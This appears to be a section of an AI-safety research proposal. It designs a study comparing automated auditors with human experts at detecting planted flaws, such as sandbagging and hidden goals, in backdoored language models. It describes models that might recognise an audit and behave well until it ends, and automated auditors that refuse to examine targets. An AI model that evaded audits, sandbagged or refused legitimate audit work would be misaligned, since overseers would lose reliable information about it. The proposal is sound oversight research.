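None of the studies so far gave automated auditors, unassisted experts and assisted experts the same set of AI models to audit, with clean controls among them. The protocol proposed here would do that. Its parts come from designs researchers have already used, but nobody has tested them together. A pilot might change the suggested numbers of models, people and hours.

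| Part of the study | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Targets | 30 models with a planted flaw, 30 clean controls and one released model |
| Auditors | One automated auditor, and 24 experts who work both alone and with its help |
| Human audits | Four for each flawed model or control (two alone, two assisted), and one per expert on the released model: 264 in all |
| Automated audits | Ten runs on each of the 61 targets |
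| Limit per audit | 8 hours for a person, $120 in model fees for an automated run |
| Main results | Differences between the arms in detection and in false alarms, measured within each target |

The human audits would take 2,112 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid alignment researchers, they would cost about $317,000.

### The targets

The flawed models should have different flaws, some harder to find than others. Some flaws, such as constant flattery, appear in most replies. Others appear only on one topic, with one kind of user, late in a long conversation or on certain coding tasks. The training method also affects how hard a flaw is to find, so the organisers could vary it, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for *AuditBench*. Their main results all come from versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so a new study should start from at least three different models.

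The organisers should choose the flaws and training methods before any auditor tests the target models. If they kept only the models whose flaws an agent finds about half the time, for instance, they would be tuning the difficulty to that agent.

Sometimes a planted flaw doesn't take hold, and an auditor who correctly reports nothing then loses a point. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models for this. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and its rate had to be more than 20 points above that of an unmodified model, Qwen3-14B, across the whole 95% interval. Only seven passed, and at that rate the organisers would have to train about 56 models to get 30 usable ones. They might do better with other models, because Sheshadri and colleagues found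 that all their Llama targets showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

Clean controls need training too, because an auditor could otherwise identify them by noticing which models had been modified. Taylor and colleagues gave two of their benign models harmless oddities. One overused double negatives, and the other sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. One of the sandbaggers also overused double negatives, so auditors couldn't use that habit to tell benign models from sandbaggers. The oddities contributed to the blue team's false accusations, which is a reason to include them, because auditors of real models also have to distinguish strange behaviour from harmful behaviour.

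A control can also have real faults that nobody planted. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a product in which a model from one company checks work written by a model from another. A review of the alarms it raised on supposedly clean reports and data found that some pointed to real defects, which Dong had introduced by accident when building the test. Without that review, those alarms would have been counted as false.

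An auditor can also provoke a model into confessing to a fault it doesn't have. When Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, pressed an unmodified Llama model to name its hidden goal, it sometimes made one up. In 9% of its answers it appeared to confess to wanting users to become emotionally attached. The organisers should therefore examine every control beforehand, list its known quirks, and investigate each alarm on a control before calling it false.

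Auditing the released model would show whether people and agents find different things in a model that nobody has tampered with. This audit can't measure recall, because nobody knows all the model's flaws, and one target isn't enough to tell which arm is better.

### The auditors and their conditions

The 24 experts should be professional model auditors, so that the baseline reflects a typical professional rather than the best human. The checklist by Wei and colleagues lists what to report about the experts.

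Before the first run, the organisers should freeze the automated auditor, including its model version, scaffold, standing instructions, tools and settings. A provider may still change a model without changing its name. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe how to detect this by asking the model a fixed set of questions again later and checking whether its answers differ more than they normally do between runs. The organisers could ask these questions at the start and end of the study.

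All auditors should have the same ways to reach the targets: using a chat window, using a programming interface, writing the first words of the target's reply, and having the target continue raw text. They would not see the targets' internals or training data, though a later study could add that access. Unassisted experts could write scripts to send prompts in bulk but could not use any AI model except the target. No auditor would have web access. Queen and colleagues ran their automated auditors under similar restrictions, starting each run in a fresh environment with the network and memory switched off.

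All auditors should receive the same task description, which should say that the model may or may not have a flaw and that finding none can be the right answer. This wording may not prevent false alarms. The AI auditor in *Audit Without Verification* (2026) had a similar instruction, yet it blamed someone in 62.6% of the clean cases in which another agent had raised a false alarm, compared with only 40.4% of the cases with a real defect.

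The task description has to be identical for everyone, because small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. When Dong added one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the number of defective programs it flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. The agent's standing instructions can stay as its developers wrote them, because they are part of the agent, just as training is part of an expert.

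With a limit of $120 per run, ten automated runs would cost up to $1,200, the price of eight hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. Assisted experts would also get one automated run, so they could stop 48 minutes earlier to keep the total cost equal.

The assisted arm also needs a fixed division of labour. Park and colleagues sorted auditing activities into those the AI does, those people and the AI do together, and those reserved for people. In this study, an expert could spend the first hour alone, then read the automated auditor's report and ask it to follow up particular leads. Only the expert would decide what goes into the final report. The expert would start alone because nearly half the students in the shopping experiment used only attacks that the AI had suggested.

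### What to do when the auditor refuses

An automated auditor may refuse to examine certain targets, and excluding those runs can distort the result. Slater and colleagues found that the auditor refused only when it had no software project to draw on, so the refusals depended on the conditions under study rather than on chance.

If the auditor refuses a request, the organisers could repeat it unchanged up to three times before recording a refusal. On a flawed model, a refusal would count as a miss, because a company relying on the auditor would not have learned of the flaw. On a clean control, a refusal would not count as a false alarm. It would not count as a correct clearance either, because an auditor that refused everything would then have a perfect record on the controls. A second analysis could exclude the refused targets from all three arms, to show how the auditor performs when it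 completes the audit. An audit that a person abandons should count the same way as a refusal.

Technical failures need a separate rule. In one of Slater and colleagues' runs, the auditor wrote its tool commands as ordinary text, so no audit took place, and the run received the lowest score. Their first judge model also refused so often that they replaced it with a panel of three others. A pilot would reveal such problems before the organisers finalise the rules.

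### Who audits which target

Each expert sees a target only once, because a person who has learned its flaw can't audit it again. A computer randomly assigns the 60 flawed models and controls so that each target goes to four experts, two working alone and two with assistance, and each expert gets ten targets, five in each arm. Unlike contestants in open competitions, the experts can't choose targets that suit them.

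Each expert's set of ten models should include a random number of flawed ones. If every set contained five flawed models, an expert who had found five would know the rest were clean. Experts should also not know the share of flawed models in the whole study.

Half the experts do their unassisted audits first, and the other half start with the assisted ones. Comparing the two halves would show whether experts who begin with assistance carry what they learned into their unassisted audits, as the students in the shopping experiment may have done. If they do, the organisers can compare only the experts' first five audits, which avoids this effect but leaves less data.

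The order of targets should also be random, so that practice and tiredness affect easy and hard targets alike. Experts should not discuss targets with each other. Taylor and colleagues required members of their blue team to disclose any information they had received about the red team's methods. They also held a 40-hour practice game to check for leaks in the model handover.

The automated auditor runs ten times on every target, starting fresh each time. People audit the released model last, and a randomly chosen half of the experts do so with assistance.

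### Scoring the reports

At the end of each audit, the auditor estimates the probability that the model has a flaw serious enough to fix and ranks up to ten findings. Every arm has the same limit, because a shorter list can look more precise. An estimate of at least 50% counts as flagging the model. An audit of a flawed model succeeds if it flags the model and describes the planted flaw in one of its top three findings. An audit of a control is a false alarm if it flags the model and nobody can confirm any of its findings.

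Adjudicators should not know which arm a finding came from. An editor outside the study could rewrite every finding to state what the model does, when it does it and how often. A second editor would check a sample from each arm against the originals, because rewriting can improve a vague claim or weaken a precise one. Conversation excerpts can also reveal their source, since an agent's prompts may not read like a person's. An assistant could reproduce the behaviour with new prompts and give the adjudicators those conversations instead. At the end, the adjudicators would guess which arm each finding came from. If they were right much more often than chance, the organisers should report that the blinding had partly failed.

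Two adjudicators judge each finding separately, and a third settles disagreements. They also judge real flaws that nobody planted and rate their severity on a scale fixed in advance. If the study counted these findings as wrong, its precision figure would have the same defect as the figure that Tu and colleagues call a human alignment rate.

An AI judge would be cheaper. *WorldAuditBench* (2026), in which AI models and about ten computer science PhD students look for faults in simulated 3D worlds, had one AI judge mark both sides' reports by the same criteria. A judge can still favour one side, as GPT-5.4 did with AI-written reviews. To look for favouritism towards related models, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had models from three companies check the same 40 agent runs for cheating. None of the 120 verdicts reported cheating, so they can't show whether the models would judge real cheating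 alike. The researchers tested that separately on five known cases. The organisers of an audit comparison should check the AI judge against human adjudicators in each arm, on both correct and mistaken findings.

Everyone should agree on which findings count before seeing any results, because that choice can decide which auditor wins. Dong compared two automated auditors on the same programs, giving each eight readings. One auditor came from a different company than the model that had written the code, and the other was a stronger model from the same company. When only findings serious enough to block the code counted, the outside auditor caught 30% of the defective programs and the same-company auditor caught about 4%. When any finding counted, the same-company auditor caught 59% and the outside auditor 34.5%. The order of their false alarm rates also reversed. Dong had registered the comparison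 under the first rule and treats the second as exploratory.

The organisers can also test their analysis on a comparison where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing two samples from the same model. The organisers could split the automated auditor's ten runs on each target into two groups of five and analyse them as if they came from different auditors. A clear difference between the groups would mean something was wrong with the analysis.

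### Separating skill from difficulty

For the main comparison, the organisers subtract one arm's success rate from another's on each flawed model, then average these differences over the 30 models. If a model's difficulty lowers both rates equally, the difference doesn't change.

This works only if both arms audited the same targets. Experts drop out, agents refuse, and someone may later want to test a new agent on a mixture of old and new targets. In those cases, the organisers can use the targets that the auditors have in common to link the results. A simple model for this is

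log-odds(success) = auditor skill + arm effect − target difficulty.

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 when the chance of success is 50%, about 1.39 when it is 80% and about −1.39 when it is 20%.

- *Auditor skill* is how much better or worse a person is than the average expert. It is zero for the average expert, and also for every run of the frozen automated auditor, because those runs differ only by chance.
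- *Arm effect* is how much better or worse the average auditor in an arm does than the average unassisted expert. It is therefore zero for unassisted experts.
- *Target difficulty* is how much a target lowers everyone's log-odds. A target that the average unassisted expert solves half the time has a difficulty of zero.

Suppose that unassisted experts audit an easy target and a medium one, while an automated auditor gets the medium target and a hard one:

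| Target | Unassisted experts | Automated auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | not tested (estimate 89%) |
| Medium | 50% | 67% |
| Hard | not tested (estimate 20%) | 33% |
| Average on the targets tested | 65% | 50% |
| Average on all three, with estimates | 50% | 63% |

Before adjusting for difficulty, the experts lead by 15 points, but they had the easier targets. On the medium target, which both arms audited, the experts' odds of success are 1 to 1 and the automated auditor's are 2 to 1, so the arm effect is log 2, or about 0.69. The automated auditor's log-odds on the hard target are about −0.69, so that target's difficulty is 0.69 + 0.69 ≈ 1.39. An average expert would have log-odds of −1.39 on it, or a 20% chance of success. An expert with a skill of 1 would have log-odds of 1 − 1.39 = −0.39, or about a 40% chance. On the easy target, the automated auditor's odds would be twice the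 experts' 4 to 1, which gives 8 to 1, or 89%. After adjusting for difficulty, the automated auditor leads by 13 points.

That conclusion depends entirely on one shared target. If the medium target happened to suit the agent, both estimates would be wrong, so a real study needs many shared targets.

The formula also assumes that any difference in difficulty between the arms is the same for every target, an assumption that may be false. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that fitted a more elaborate statistical model to the answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems, and other research that found differences between what people and machines find difficult. The proposed study can measure such differences because every arm audits every flawed model. For example, it would show whether agents do relatively badly on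 flaws that emerge only late in a conversation.

The simple formula also assumes that every target separates good auditors from poor ones equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the same assumption on eight safety benchmarks, with AI models as the test-takers, and rejected it on all eight. Some questions separated the models about ten times as sharply as others. A richer formula estimates how sharply each target separates auditors, but these estimates are unreliable with few test-takers. Even with up to 192 models, the researchers needed statistical constraints to keep their estimates stable. With 24 experts, using the simple formula for linking and basing the main conclusion on the differences within targets is safer.

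### How many targets and auditors

The flaws in the 30 models are a sample of those auditors might face, and the 24 experts are a sample of the people the organisers could have hired. Different flaws or experts would have given a different result, so the margin of error has to account for variation in both.

Treating every audit as an independent observation makes the margin of error too small, because audits of the same target, or by the same person, tend to succeed or fail together. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that this can understate the uncertainty by a factor of three or more. It recommends a statistical model with separate random terms for sessions and test items, an approach that would also work for auditors and targets. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes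 that leaving out the term for individual questions loses the benefit of asking everyone the same questions. For studies with fewer than a few hundred observations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods instead of the usual formulas for intervals.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating before a study whether it is large enough to test its hypothesis. Suppose that the measured difference between two arms varies from one target to the next with a standard deviation of 0.4, or 40 percentage points. With *n* targets, the 95% interval for the average difference extends about 1.96 × 0.4/√*n* on either side. For a margin *w*, the number of targets needed is

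*n* = (1.96 × 0.4 / *w*)².

This gives about 28 targets for a margin of ±0.15 and about 62 for ±0.10. An exact calculation for samples this small adds about two targets in each case, so the proposal has 30. The study could therefore detect a lead of 20 points but would probably miss one of 5.

The figure of 0.4 is an assumption that a pilot should check. Part of it is real variation, because an agent may be far better on some flaws and far worse on others. The rest is luck, since only two unassisted experts audit each target. Repeat runs can't replace new targets. If the real variation were 0.3 and luck accounted for the rest, ten automated runs per target would give a margin of about ±0.144. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to about ±0.139, while 30 more targets would reduce it to about ±0.10.

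The number of experts matters in a similar way. Suppose their individual success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. For 30 targets, the margin would be about ±0.15 with 24 experts. If four experts did the same number of audits, it would be about ±0.20, because one unusually good or bad expert would affect a quarter of the human results.

The automated arm has only one auditor, so the study can show only how that version compares with experts, however many runs it includes. A claim about automated auditors in general would require testing several from different developers.

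### What a flag means outside the study

Half the targets in the proposed study have a planted flaw, and serious flaws of that kind are presumably much rarer among real models. Even if an auditor performs exactly as well in practice, its accusations will then be right less often. Suppose it detects 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones:

| Among 1,000 models | Half are flawed | 1% are flawed |
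|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 500 | 10 |
| Flawed models flagged | 400 | 8 |
| Clean models flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400/450 ≈ 89% | 8/107 ≈ 7.5% |

The study should therefore report detection and false alarm rates separately, so that readers can calculate the share for their own situation. If *r* is the proportion of models that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

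share of flags that are right = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

When flaws are rare, lowering the false alarm rate improves this share far more than raising the detection rate can. If 1% of models are flawed, and an auditor detected only 60% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, about 38% of the models it flagged would be flawed. But it would miss four of the ten flawed models instead of two.

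Thirty controls are too few to confirm a very low false alarm rate. If an auditor flagged none of them, its true rate could still be nearly 10%. If 1% of models are flawed and the auditor detects 80% of those, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.8% for half its flags to be right. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 370 controls with no false alarms. An agent could audit that many, but people would need almost 3,000 hours to audit them all once.

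### What the design can't equalise

The automated auditor may have learned about planted flaws during training. Prasanna and colleagues avoided this in their *AuditBench* test by using Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ends before *AuditBench* appeared. Newer models may have been trained on text about *AuditBench*, so a new study needs unpublished flaws, ideally of kinds that *AuditBench* does not contain. Experts have read the literature too, but the organisers can ask them what they remember.

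Experts get tired and learn from one audit to the next, while an agent that starts fresh each time does neither. Random ordering spreads these effects evenly across targets but doesn't remove them, so the experts' average over ten audits may differ from what they would achieve in a single real one.

A capable model might recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. The study can't show which kind of auditor would be better at exposing such a model because, according to Prasanna and colleagues, no model with planted flaws yet does this reliably.

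Automated audits are also easier to run in parallel than expert audits, and no budget can remove this difference. Ten automated runs can finish in the time of one, whereas ten experts cost ten times as much and have to coordinate.

Because no single budget is fair to both sides, the study should report results at several. Experts would submit a provisional report after one, two and four hours and at the end, without learning whether they were right. The automated auditor would do the same after spending $12 and $120. Another agent would then combine its ten runs into one report, for a total of about $1,200. Combining runs requires care because it can add false alarms. Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading flagged it. Going from one reading to eight raised detection from 10.7% to 30.0%, but the eight readings together also flagged 16% of the correct programs.

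The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Cost per target | Unassisted experts | Automated auditor |
|---|---|---|
| $120 to $150 | One hour: 15% detected, 5% false alarms | One run: 35% detected, 10% false alarms |
| $1,200 | Eight hours: 55% detected, 8% false alarms | Ten runs combined: 50% detected, 25% false alarms |

With these figures, a company with $150 to spend on each model would find more flaws with the automated auditor, but would also get twice as many false alarms. With $1,200, it would find more flaws and get fewer false alarms by hiring an expert. The report should also give the elapsed time, because some companies need an answer within an hour. They could run the agent ten times in parallel if each run is short enough, but they could not get eight hours of work from one expert.
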